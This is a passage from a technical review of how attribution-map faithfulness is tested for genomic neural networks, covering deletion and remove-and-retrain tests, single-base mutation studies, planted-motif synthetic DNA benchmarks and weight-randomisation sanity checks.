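The unknown symbol removes information most cleanly, but a network's training data may have contained few or no such symbols. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that the output in deletion and insertion tests may change for this reason alone. Substituting a random base gives a valid DNA string, but a quarter of the time the new base is the same as the original. Random bases can also create new patterns, and Kurth and colleagues advise caution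 about the version of their test that uses them.

Replacing a base with its complement (A with T, C with G and the reverse) always changes the letter but never the GC content. On the GC-counting network, complement masking would therefore give a completely flat curve for any map, while masking with N would make the prediction fall. If an analyst runs both and finds this pattern, the network probably relies on base composition.

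Another option is to blank out some bases during training, as Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) did in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*. They did this to improve accuracy, which it barely did (the false-positive rate went from 0.030 to 0.029). But it should also make a later deletion test easier to interpret, because the training data included some sequences with missing bases. It would help less when the test deletes half the sequence, unless training also used masks that large.

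### Remove and retrain

A more drastic way to deal with unfamiliar input is to train new networks on the masked data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, they replaced the top-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained networks from scratch on the modified images and measured accuracy. If a method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall more than when the same number of random pixels are replaced.

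Their random control shows that unfamiliar input can badly distort a deletion test. The original network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. Networks retrained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative gradients) were no better than the random order, and usually worse, on all three image datasets. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than the random order. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* ran the same test on a smaller image dataset. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients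 or DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone.

The ROAR result doesn't show that integrated gradients are unfaithful, because ROAR measures whether the removed features held information that a retrained network couldn't get from other features. Suppose every bound sequence in a dataset has two sites, A and B, the unbound sequences have neither, and the trained network uses only A. A faithful map marks only A. Deleting A everywhere and retraining produces a network that uses B and is just as accurate, so the faithful map would appear worthless under ROAR. A map that marked both sites would score better, even though the original network ignores B.

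Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model and that redundancy can hide a feature's importance until all its substitutes are gone. They try to detect redundancy by masking several different shares of the input and looking for a sudden drop in performance. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way of choosing baselines, also notes that ROAR indicates the key features in a dataset more than it measures one particular model.

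Hooker and colleagues' own toy example illustrates the difference, perhaps more than they intended. They generated data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

where only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry the signal $z$. They fitted a linear model by least squares and tried the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, masking those 12 quickly reduced accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held up until the informative features started to go, at 75%. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, because the ranking was completely wrong.

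It was wrong about the data, but the fitted model does use the other 12 features. All 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$, and a least-squares fit subtracts some features from others to cancel it. The fitted weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d} + 0.01}$$

and these are generally non-zero for features where $\mathbf{a}$ is zero. Masking those features brings the noise back. So the plain deletion test was right that this model depended on them, and ROAR was right that a new model could manage without them. Something similar could happen in a genomic network that uses flanking sequence to correct for an assay's bias.

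Another drawback of ROAR is that its masks can leak the label. If they form neat clumps in bound sequences and scatter in unbound ones, for example, a retrained network can learn to predict binding from the clumps. The retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all, which is feasible for a small convolutional network on ChIP-seq data but hardly for a large genomic language model. Their poor results for integrated gradients may not carry over to DNA, because neighbouring pixels are usually much more redundant than neighbouring bases.

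### Finding the mutation that changed the prediction

Ozbulak and colleagues changed single bases, a much smaller edit than masking half a sequence. They studied translation initiation sites, the places on an RNA where the cell starts making a protein. Their network read 203 bases around a candidate start codon (the letters ATG) and classified it as real or not. They took 1,195 real sites that the network had classified correctly and made all 600 possible single-base changes to each, leaving the start codon alone. The network classified 18,682 of the 717,000 mutants (2.6%) as not being start sites.

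In each of those mutants, one known base had changed the model's decision. Ozbulak and colleagues explained each decision with seven methods and counted a hit when the highest-scoring base fell in the mutated codon, the group of three letters containing the mutation. For mutations in the Kozak sequence, a short pattern around the start codon that helps initiation, they counted a hit anywhere in the pattern. The table gives the percentage of hits for four of the seven.

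| Where the mutation was | LRP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 45.1 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 7.0 |
| Kozak sequence | 46.7 | 46.0 | 32.8 | 13.3 |
| Upstream of the start | 29.6 | 28.0 | 20.1 | 7.3 |
| Downstream, creating a stop codon | 97.9 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 11.4 |
| Downstream, any other | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

They concluded that LRP was the most accurate method, but its overall lead over integrated gradients is less than one percentage point. The gap between the last two rows is much larger. Most methods found new stop codons almost every time, wherever they were, but the best method found only 3.6% of other downstream mutations. Picking one of the roughly 68 codons at random would find about 1.5%. On average, LRP's top base was 0.8 codons from a new stop codon but 15.9 codons from other downstream mutations.

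Ozbulak and colleagues suspect that the quality of the model contributes to this. The test may also penalize faithful maps when the mutation is weak. Suppose a network adds up evidence and predicts a start site when the total is above zero. One feature contributes +5.0 and another −4.9, so the total is 0.1. A mutation elsewhere contributes −0.2, and the total falls to −0.1. The mutation changes the prediction, but the −4.9 is still the strongest evidence against a start site, so a faithful map should give that feature its largest negative score. A new stop codon may be strong enough to overturn the prediction by itself, in which case it should have the largest negative score. Reporting the hit rate separately for large and small changes in the prediction would show how much of the gap weak mutations explain.

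The stop-codon result is good evidence that this network's maps can be faithful. It is less clear that the network learned how initiation works, since a stop codon further along ends translation early but does not usually prevent the ribosome from starting. Checking for stop codons does help to recognise real start sites, though. About 5% of random codons are stops, so only about 11% of random stretches of 46 codons would have none, whereas the beginning of a real protein-coding sequence normally has none. The network has probably learned to check whether the sequence after the ATG looks like part of a gene. If so, a map that highlights the stop codon is faithful to the network but does not show what the ribosome responds to when it starts translation.

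Kernel SHAP scored only 7%, even though it perturbs the input, as this test does. With 203 bases, it may have needed many more samples than it got.

### The 2026 audit of five transcription factors

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhou and colleagues argued that genomics relies too much on hand-picked examples of good explanations, and they ran a broader audit to support that argument. They fine-tuned three pretrained models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3 (a recent version of the Nucleotide Transformer), to predict TF binding. They explained all three with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and a fifth method abbreviated CJ, presumably the categorical Jacobian, which records how substitutions at each position change a model's outputs.

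The five TFs make a reasonable stress test because their binding sites differ so much. CTCF has a long, distinctive motif, and GATA1 has a short one. MAX binds CACGTG, which many related proteins also bind. SP1 prefers GC-rich sites, and TBP binds the TATA box, which is rich in As and Ts. The audit used UniBind, a database of sites supported by both ChIP-seq data and a motif match, as its reference for where each protein binds.

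The audit made three comparisons. The first was between explanation methods, and the low agreement described earlier was not due to one odd model or TF. The second used areas under deletion and insertion curves, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that explanations often fail to reflect the model's decision process. The third measured how well high scores overlapped with the UniBind sites. LIME's scores fell exactly on the annotated site in one sequence, but in another the high scores lay entirely outside it. For most of the five TFs, misses like the second were far more common.

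Before blaming the explanation methods, it is worth checking how well the models had learned the task. Zhou and colleagues describe their performance as non-trivial, which is a low bar. These are the test accuracies of the two better models:

| Model | CTCF | GATA1 | MAX | SP1 | TBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| NTv3 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.853 |

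DNABERT-2 was weaker, with 0.804 for CTCF, 0.797 for TBP and 0.587 for MAX. If the two classes were about equal in size, 0.587 is not far above guessing, and a map of that model could miss the MAX motif because the model never learned it. SP1 and TBP are the two hardest TFs for both models in the table. Averages over the three models mix good and poor models, so the breakdown by model is more informative.

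Weak models can't explain all of these misses, however. HyenaDNA and NTv3 predicted CTCF, GATA1 and MAX fairly well, and if the maps usually missed the site for most of the five TFs, at least one of those TFs must be among these three.

A flat deletion curve is hardest to interpret for SP1. If a model has learned that SP1 binds GC-rich regions, the evidence may be spread over the whole sequence. Masking 10 bases out of 200 then removes about a twentieth of it, so the curve would be flat even if the map ranked the bases perfectly. The overlap score would also be low, because the map correctly spreads its scores outside the annotated site. Comparing N masking with complement masking would help, as would checking whether predictions for shuffled SP1 sequences stay high.

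The deletion and insertion areas also favour some methods. An ISM score is almost the same measurement as the first step of a deletion curve, and LIME also relies on predictions for altered sequences. If either method beats integrated gradients on deletion, part of the reason may be that it was built from the same kind of edit. The test is still useful, because a poor result despite this advantage counts against a perturbation method. With DNABERT-2, changing one base can also alter where the neighbouring tokens begin and end, so the measured effect may not come from that base alone.

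The UniBind comparison tests biological validity, but it assumes that the model has learned the annotated site. A protein can be present in a region without touching its own motif, for instance by attaching to another protein that binds the DNA. This matters especially for TBP, because many human promoters that recruit it have no clear TATA box. A model might recognise such a promoter from other features, and a map that showed those features would be faithful to the model but get a low overlap score. Longer sites also overlap more with a random map. In a 200-base sequence, a 19-base CTCF site covers 9.5% of the positions and a 10-base GATA1 site covers 5%, so their overlap scores aren't directly comparable without a random baseline for each.

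The audit's most secure finding is that the methods disagree, because showing this requires neither masking nor known correct answers. The overlap results are solid evidence that a biologist who takes the tallest letters as the binding site will often be wrong. Many of the maps probably also misrepresent the models, but the audit's evidence for this is weaker, since sequence composition, unfamiliar inputs and weak models could each produce some of the same results.

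### A more favourable result for DNABERT-2

Kurth and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about one of the same models, DNABERT-2. They fine-tuned it on two other tasks and explained its predictions with AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention layers. The tasks were to distinguish human promoters without a TATA box from random coding regions, using 251-base sequences, and fruit-fly enhancers from random genomic regions, using sequences with a median length of 2,142 bases. For comparison, they used ordinary LRP to explain a convolutional network on each task.

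A substantial share of the relevance went to two special tokens that DNABERT-2 adds, one at the start of each sequence and one at the end, rather than to the DNA. This share grew with sequence length. Kurth and colleagues removed the two tokens and rescaled the remaining scores. These scores can still rank the bases, so a deletion test makes sense, but they no longer represent shares of the prediction.

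They also had to convert scores for tokens into scores for bases. If a six-base token has a relevance of 0.6, each base can receive the full 0.6 or an equal share of 0.1. Dividing preserves the total, but copying gave better agreement with the convolutional network. They suggest that dividing dilutes the score of a few important bases that share a token with unimportant ones. However, agreement between two models isn't evidence that either map is faithful, so this is a fairly weak reason to prefer copying.

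The deletion test masked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each sequence, starting with either the most or the least important parts. Replacing the most important parts with unknown or complementary bases generally lowered DNABERT-2's prediction more than the convolutional network's. Masking up to 20% of the least important parts only slightly changed either model's predictions.

The second result is more valuable because it shows that blanking a fifth of the sequence doesn't by itself wreck the prediction, so unfamiliar input can't explain the whole fall when the important parts are blanked. The comparison between the two networks is less convincing. On promoters, DNABERT-2 had a test accuracy of 94% and the convolutional network 84.6%, so DNABERT-2's predictions may have started out more confident and had more room to drop. Kurth and colleagues don't report results for a random order, so the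 two networks can't be compared by their margin over random.

Their database check was also easier to pass than the audit's. They clustered the high-scoring segments with TF-MoDISco and looked up the resulting patterns in JASPAR. Every pattern from DNABERT-2 matched a known motif, which shows that recurring patterns in the maps resemble real motifs. The audit tested whether each map highlighted the right place in its sequence, and a method can do badly at that even when its recurring patterns match known motifs.

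The promoter patterns were mostly GC boxes, and the promoters had a GC content of 62%, compared with 48% for the coding regions. Kurth and colleagues accept that the model may be using GC-rich regions to tell the classes apart, and that some matches could be spurious. Replacing bases with their complements leaves the total number of Gs and Cs unchanged, yet DNABERT-2 responded to the replacement, which suggests that it does more than count Gs and Cs. It could still rely on a common pair such as CG, which becomes GC when each base is replaced by its complement. On the fruit-fly enhancers, DNABERT-2 and the convolutional network had nearly the same accuracy (78% and 77%), but their maps agreed much less.

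The favourable result is therefore real, but it covers only two datasets and one explanation method per model. Kurth and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other models. It doesn't contradict the audit, which tested neither AttnLRP nor these tasks. The audit's DNABERT-2 also predicted binding much less accurately than Kurth and colleagues' version recognised promoters.

There is also some reason for caution when relevance propagation (LRP) wins deletion tests, because its rules are adjustable. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studied three models that read a cell's gene activity instead of its DNA, and found that LRP had the highest faithfulness for all of them. But it had used the same deletion measure to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model. It ranked the genes on one set of cells and masked them in another, which guards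 against a ranking that fits only particular cells but doesn't remove the advantage of tuning LRP to the measure later used to compare it with the other methods.

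## Planting known motifs in synthetic DNA

In a planted-motif test, the experimenter generates artificial DNA, inserts the motifs that determine each sequence's label, trains a network on the sequences and checks whether attribution maps highlight the inserted bases. Unlike in a deletion test, the experimenter knows in advance which bases should score highly. However, this knowledge comes from how the labels were made, and the network may have learned another way to predict them.

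### Building the sequences

The experimenter first needs a background sequence, usually random bases drawn at fixed frequencies. Using the human genome's frequencies (about 30% each for A and T and 20% each for C and G) keeps the GC content realistic, and shuffling real sequences preserves more of their properties. Inserting the best match to a motif every time makes the task easy, and a network can succeed by recognising only part of the fixed string. Sampling each base from the motif's frequency matrix gives a more natural mixture of strong and weak sites. The experimenter then needs one rule for placing the sites and another for assigning labels based on them.

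*DeepGeSeq* (2026) still uses the simplest design. To test its software library, it inserts motifs from a pool of four into 25,000 random sequences of 500 bases and labels each sequence by which motifs it contains. A network can solve this task by detecting each motif separately, without learning how motifs combine.

Adding decoy motifs makes the task harder. Greenside and colleagues tested their interaction maps on 60,000 sequences of 200 bases. A third contained one or two sites for the TF ELF1, a third contained one or two for SIX5, and the remaining third, the positives, contained both kinds. They also scattered AP1 and TAL1 sites over all three groups. These motifs carried no information about the label, so a good map should leave them out. Their network classified the held-out sequences perfectly. It can't have done so just by counting sites, because a sequence with two ELF1 sites is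 negative, while a sequence with one ELF1 site and one SIX5 site is positive.

Even a carefully designed synthetic dataset can let a network classify sequences without learning the planted interactions. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, tested whether attention layers reveal which TFs work together. Each positive sequence contained three pairs of motifs from a list of interacting pairs, with the two motifs in each pair 8 to 15 bases apart. Each negative sequence contained one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 bases apart. Because both classes use the same pool, no single motif reveals the label. But positives have six sites and negatives have at most three, so a network could separate the classes by counting sites. It could also detect any two sites close together, without learning which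 pairs are on the list. Negatives with six sites, some of them in close pairs that are not on the list, would prevent both shortcuts.

### Scores and what chance would give

The usual score evaluates the map as a classifier, measuring how well it ranks bases inside planted motifs (positives) above all other bases (negatives). If a 200-base sequence contains one 10-base motif, choosing bases at random gives a precision of 5% on average.

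AUROC hides this imbalance. Suppose a map gives its 19 highest scores to background bases and its next 10 to the motif. The motif bases outrank 171 of the 190 background bases, so the AUROC is 0.90, which looks excellent. Yet a biologist who took the top 19 bases would find none of the motif. Average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, takes the precision at each point in the ranking where a motif base turns up and averages these values:

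$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{k}{19+k} \approx 0.21$$

Random scores would average about 0.07 in a sequence this short, and closer to 0.05 in longer sequences with the same share of motif bases. The map therefore scores better than chance but is still far from locating the motif.

Even a faithful map will not usually reach an average precision of 1, because some positions in a motif accept almost any base. If only six of a motif's ten positions matter to the network, and the map ranks those six first and the other four no higher than background positions, its average precision is about 0.65. Majdandzic and colleagues also used cosine similarity, which handles this better because they compared each map with the motif's base frequencies minus 0.25. That target is zero at positions where all four bases are equally common.

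Some studies score overlap instead. They find the stretch with the highest total score, as long as the motif, and measure how much of the motif it covers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint, give the chance level for a motif of length $L$ in a sequence of length $N$ as

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

The chance level is about 5.2% for 10 bases in 200. Across 268 TFs with 512-base sequences, it ranged from 1.2% to 4.3% purely because the motifs differed in length. It is higher if sites tend to lie near the middle, as they do when researchers cut sequences around the summits of peaks. For CTCF, it rose from 3.9% to 7.0%. In a synthetic dataset with every motif planted at the centre, a map that highlighted the centre of every sequence would get a perfect score without using any information from the network.

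Han and Kim correct a raw score $s$ for its chance level $\pi$ with $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. On their own models, the correction lowered the score for GATA1 from 0.502 to 0.479 and for MAX from 0.339 to 0.314, so it hardly affected the comparison. It matters more for low raw scores, such as 0.009 for SP1 and 0.013 for TBP, which a reader might take for weak success but which fall just below zero after correction.

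### A simulation closer to real chromatin

Simple simulations can favour methods that fail on harder ones. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) argue in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* that random backgrounds with uniformly scattered motifs leave out much of what makes regulatory DNA difficult. Real TFs often bind together, and the motifs of activating TFs tend to lie near the middle of a regulatory region.

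Their pipeline takes this arrangement from measured data. They used 400-base regions around accessibility peaks in one human cell line as positives, and regions accessible only in other cell types as negatives. The motif-discovery program HOMER found patterns enriched in the positives, and a second program, FIMO, located matches to those patterns in both classes. They then dinucleotide-shuffled each positive sequence and put the detected matches back in their original positions. This kept the spacing and combinations of the known motifs but scrambled any motif that HOMER had missed.

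For each negative sequence, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive sequence and inserted the negative sequence's own motif matches. This gave both classes similar backgrounds, so a model would gain little from counting GC content. They then ran FIMO again to catch motifs that the shuffling had created by chance.

Prakash and colleagues built five such datasets, one per cell line. On each dataset, they fine-tuned two networks pretrained on real genomic data, one with the DeepSEA Beluga design and one with the Basset design. They also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on short gapped patterns. They compared 19 versions of six explanation methods by average precision, using the 10,000 training sequences that the DeepSEA-type network most confidently classified as positive.

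DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by ISM. The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between DeepLIFT's two rules. Shuffled copies of the sequence consistently worked better as baselines than all zeros or average base frequencies, though the gains tapered off after 20 copies. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than plain gradient × input. Using too few steps can't explain this, since 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results. Along the path from baseline to sequence, the network's output sometimes moved away from its final value before reaching it, which supports the suspicion that the network responds erratically to "half A, half C" inputs.

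The clearest failure was GradCAM, a method from computer vision that scores positions inside a convolutional layer. It gives each filter $k$ a single weight, the average gradient over all $L$ positions, and then adds up the weighted responses $A^k_i$ at each position $i$:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_i}, \qquad \text{score}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_i\Big)$$

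Suppose a filter's response matters only in the central tenth of the sequence, so its gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The averaged weight is then 0.1 everywhere, and a match at the edge scores the same as one in the middle. Keeping a separate gradient for each position of the same layer did much better with the DeepSEA-type network.

A GradCAM-based method had done well in an earlier test, where the network only had to detect a TAL1 motif in 1,000 random bases. A single first-layer filter can detect the motif's short core, CAGATG, so the surrounding bases hardly mattered, and the test could not have shown the weakness that the new one exposed.

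DeepLIFT's lead calls for more caution, partly because Shrikumar and Kundaje helped to invent it. The labels in these datasets also came from real cells, not from a rule applied to the planted motifs. The answer key therefore lists motifs that are more common in open regions, whether or not a particular copy affects the label or the prediction. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that some of these sites may lack the context they need to be bound, in which case ISM's low scores for them would be correct but counted as errors. They also suggest that mutating one base may not disrupt a motif enough. Replacing whole sites would help to separate these two explanations for the low scores.

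### What newer simulators control

Software now lets a tester vary one difficulty at a time. Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022) designed *seqgra* to generate sequences from written rules, train a network on them and compare its attribution maps with the rules. In their simplest examples, each class has its own fixed string at the centre of the sequence. In harder ones, a variable motif replaces the string, first at the centre and then at a random position. In the hardest, every class contains the same motifs, and only their combination, order or spacing distinguishes the classes. The program records whether each base belongs to the background or to the rule.

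Krismer and colleagues mainly used this approach to choose between network designs. With enough data, all the designs in one comparison approached perfect classification, but some needed up to 100,000 more examples than others. They also measured how closely each network's attribution maps matched the rule, a score they called "grammar recovery". Using this score to grade networks assumes that the explanation method is sound, whereas a benchmark of explanation methods assumes that the network is. A poor match can't by itself show whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

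*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) gives finer control over the planted motifs. Users can set each motif's length and average information content, the number of sites per sequence, their orientation and whether they cluster around the middle. Motifs can belong to groups that tend to appear together, or form pairs with a fixed gap; a negative gap makes the two sites overlap. Users can vary these settings to find where a method starts to fail. Ferenc and colleagues tested a conventional motif-discovery program and found that it reliably detected long, well-defined motifs, with a lower limit of 6 bases at an average of 1.4 bits per position. Testing attribution maps across a similar range of motifs would be more informative than reporting one average over motifs of every strength.

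The program can also edit real DNA by masking or moving a known site. These edits help check what a trained network responds to, whether or not it was trained on synthetic data.

### Finding the motifs but missing the rule

An attribution map can mark every planted base without showing how the motifs combine. *Beyond Motif Localization*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests localization and combination separately. The researchers trained networks on DNA generated from known grammars of motif order, spacing and logical combination, then applied five attribution methods to them. They tested whether the maps located the motifs, and also computed a Grammar Satisfiability Score, which checks whether the signs of the attributions satisfy the grammar's Boolean logic. Maps that located motifs well often failed the second test when the grammar required several motifs together or made a motif's effect depend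 on context. The saliency patterns also persisted as the researchers progressively randomised the networks' parameters, which is a separate reason to doubt the maps.

The finding is plausible, since a list of scores has little room for a rule. In the earlier two-site example, integrated gradients gave identical scores for AND and OR. But a low rule score does not necessarily mean that the map misreports the network. Suppose a network computes the logit

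$$20s_1 + 20s_2 - 30$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ say whether each site is present. The logit is −30 with neither site, −10 with one and +10 with both, so the network classifies an AND dataset almost perfectly. Yet the logit only adds up evidence, and its interaction term is zero. A map of this network should credit the first site with +20 even when the second is absent, although under the grammar one site alone is worth nothing. That map breaks the grammar's logic and describes the logit exactly.

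Another approach is to look for the rule across many maps. Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026) do this with a statistical model, *BaGGLS*. They planted the two halves of the REST motif, in a fixed order and spacing, in random 500-base sequences and trained five small convolutional networks, which reached an average AUROC of 0.91. They explained these networks using integrated gradients and used FIMO to mark every stretch resembling one of 755 known human motifs. They scored each motif match by its average attribution and each pair by the product of its two scores. They then fitted BaGGLS, a regression that predicts each sequence's class from 1,500 of these terms, about half of them pairs. It assumes that most terms have no effect and shrinks their coefficients towards zero.

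The pair of REST halves was among the 20 largest effects in 82.7% of the test sets, compared with 1.3% expected from a random ranking. The individual halves were in the top 20 in 68.4% and 76.6% of the sets. The pair's median rank was 4, compared with 15 and 14 for the halves. BaGGLS can therefore recover a planted combination from noisy maps, even when hundreds of irrelevant motifs are present.

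It is less clear that the method recovers an interaction inside the network. Multiplying two attribution scores gives a high value whenever the map highlights both sites, even if the network only adds their effects. A pair that often appears together in positive sequences could therefore rank highly whether or not the network has learned an interaction between them. Lemanczyk and colleagues also point out that BaGGLS can't find a dependency that the network never learned. Removing the two sites separately and together would show how the network combines them, so a high-ranking pair is best treated as a candidate for that experiment.

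### Why the planted motifs may be the wrong answer key

The main objection to planted-motif tests is that a network can predict the labels correctly without following the rule the experimenter used to assign them. The objection also assumes that a faithful map must show what the trained network uses. If both are true, comparing the map with the planted motifs does not establish whether the map is faithful.

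The first premise holds by construction in most synthetic datasets, but not in the one from Prakash and colleagues. The second is the definition of faithfulness. Any dispute is therefore about the third, especially how often what it describes happens in practice.

A network can ignore some of the features that determine the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained an image network on synthetic pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left the centre blank and been marked wrong there, because the answer key included the central objects. A program that highlighted every object without using the network would have scored perfectly. Benchmarks with this flaw can therefore rank methods wrongly, by rewarding those that highlight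 anything that looks like a motif.

There is some evidence that the problem is less common with DNA. *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* (2025) reports simulations of more than 1,000 motif-based rules, in which most models, across several network designs, captured the motifs and their interactions. This is good reason to think planted-motif tests are often informative when the data are plentiful and the design has no easy shortcut, but it does not establish that a particular trained network learned its rule. In the same simulations, motifs read from shallow parts of a network overlapped with those read from gradients but were not identical, so even when a network has learned the motifs, there may be no single obvious set to check an explanation against.

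Models trained on real genomes give more cause for concern. *Learning In-Silico Maps of Transcription Factor Binding and Cooperativity interactions* reports that such models often predict a transcription factor's binding from broad associations with other motifs. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* compared five genomic language models on 650 sequences, including scrambled controls, and found that they failed to learn rules about where a site must lie. If a model has not learned such a rule, a faithful explanation cannot show the model using it.

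### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection by designing the network as well as the data. In their main example, the network must say which of several colours covers the most pixels. It recognises a colour with

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value equals the target and 0 otherwise. The sum exceeds 2 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but because Zhang and colleagues chose every weight, they know that each pixel of a target colour matters and that all of them matter equally.

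This revealed faults that training could not have caused. DeepSHAP, for example, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative scores, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately added channels that are inactive for the colours in the dataset but respond to any other colour by feeding random signals into the count. Replacing pixels with an unfamiliar colour then changes the output for reasons unrelated to the pixels' importance. This confirms that unfamiliar inputs can make a deletion test misleading, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the experimenters chose how severe the effect would be.

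This certainty comes from using a network that nobody uses in practice. A hand-built network lacks the redundant filters and leftover random weights that training produces, and these may cause trouble for an explanation method. Zhang and colleagues accept that evaluating methods only on designed networks could be biased, so they treat their test as a way to reject methods. Failing on a simple network with known weights is a bad sign, but passing is only weak evidence that a method works on trained networks.

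Their main example also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because counting pixels is additive until the final step converts the counts into probabilities. One could build a DNA version from motif detectors and join two of them with an AND rule. The weights would show exactly which bases the network used, but the experimenter would still have to decide whether the scores should measure the loss from removing a site, which gives each site 1, or the site's share of the total, which gives each 0.5.

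### Checking the network before grading the map

A more practical option is to keep the trained network and test whether it responds to the planted motifs before scoring any attribution map. This test needs no attribution method because the experimenter knows where every site is. Han and Kim use a suitable comparison on real sequences. They record the prediction for the original sequence, for the sequence with the motif replaced by other bases of the same composition, and for the sequence with an unrelated stretch of equal length replaced instead. If the three predictions were 0.95, 0.40 and 0.93, the drop specific to the motif would be 0.93 − 0.40 = 0.53.

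A second check is to insert motifs into random backgrounds, as in global importance analysis. *Tangermeme*, which describes a toolkit for such experiments, includes a simulation that also shuffles the inserted sequence afterwards to see whether its effect disappears. In a planted-motif benchmark, a site should stay in the answer key only if the network responds to it in at least one of these tests. Redundant sites need to be removed together as well as separately.

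Destroying all the planted motifs at once is also a useful test. If the prediction stays high, the network is using something other than those motifs, and its maps can't be graded against them. Han and Kim found a similar problem in models trained on real DNA. Their SP1 model gave random sequences an average score of 0.946, compared with 0.917 for true binding sites. Their TBP model gave random sequences 0.983 and true sites 0.745. Maps of these models recovered the motifs no better than chance, and Han and Kim reasonably conclude that there was little in the models for the maps to show.

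Random sequences alone are not a reliable screen, though. The MAX model scored random sequences almost as highly as true sites (0.861 versus 0.873), yet its maps recovered the motif well above chance. A network may classify a sequence as positive without the motif and still respond to the motif when it is present. Replacing the motif tests more directly whether the network responds to it.

Testing whether a network has learned a rule about motifs requires separate interventions. For Jabeen and Ben-Hur's dataset, one could take a positive sequence and spread its six sites at least 40 bases apart. A network that relies on close pairs should now classify the sequence as negative, while the prediction of one that counts sites should not change. Swapping motifs between pairs, so that the close pairs are no longer on the list, would show whether the network had learned which motifs belong together.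 Only a network that passes both tests can fairly be used to test whether a map reveals the pairing rule.

Like a deletion test, this check favors methods that also work by replacing bases. The bias is smaller, but still present, if the check is used only to decide which whole sites belong in the key, and not how the bases within them should rank. The check also assumes that the network behaves sensibly on edited sequences. This assumption is more defensible here than on real DNA, because a random replacement in a random background looks much like the rest of the training data.

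## Randomising and retraining the model

Deletion and planted-motif tests mostly keep the network fixed and change the DNA. In a sanity check, the analyst instead damages the network, explains the same sequence again and compares the two maps. If they match, the explanation can't have depended on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such checks for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. Neither needs known motifs or laboratory data, so both are easy to apply to DNA models.

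### Randomising the weights

The analyst first uses the trained network to compute attribution maps for a few hundred held-out sequences. The analyst then gives the output layer fresh random weights, like those it had before training, and recomputes the maps for the same sequences. This is repeated with the next layer down also randomised, and so on until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others, which shows how much a map depends on each layer. The baseline and the choice of output must stay the same throughout, because changing either would also change the maps.

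For DNA, a sensible similarity measure is the Spearman rank correlation, calculated from one signed score per position (the score of the base that is present). The overlap between the two maps' top 20 bases is a useful second measure, because the two can differ a lot. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) compared three ways of perturbing DNA in genomic models. The three methods' rankings of DNA elements had correlations of 0.75 to 0.89, but shared only about 30% of their top 100.

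Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for failure. Unrelated maps should have a signed correlation near 0, so 0.9 after full randomisation is a clear failure and 0.05 is a clear pass. Values in between are harder to judge. For 100 photographs, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.28 between the maps from a trained network and those from a fully randomised one, but an overlap of 0.04 between the selected regions. The paper's method evidently uses the weights, but something else also shapes its maps.

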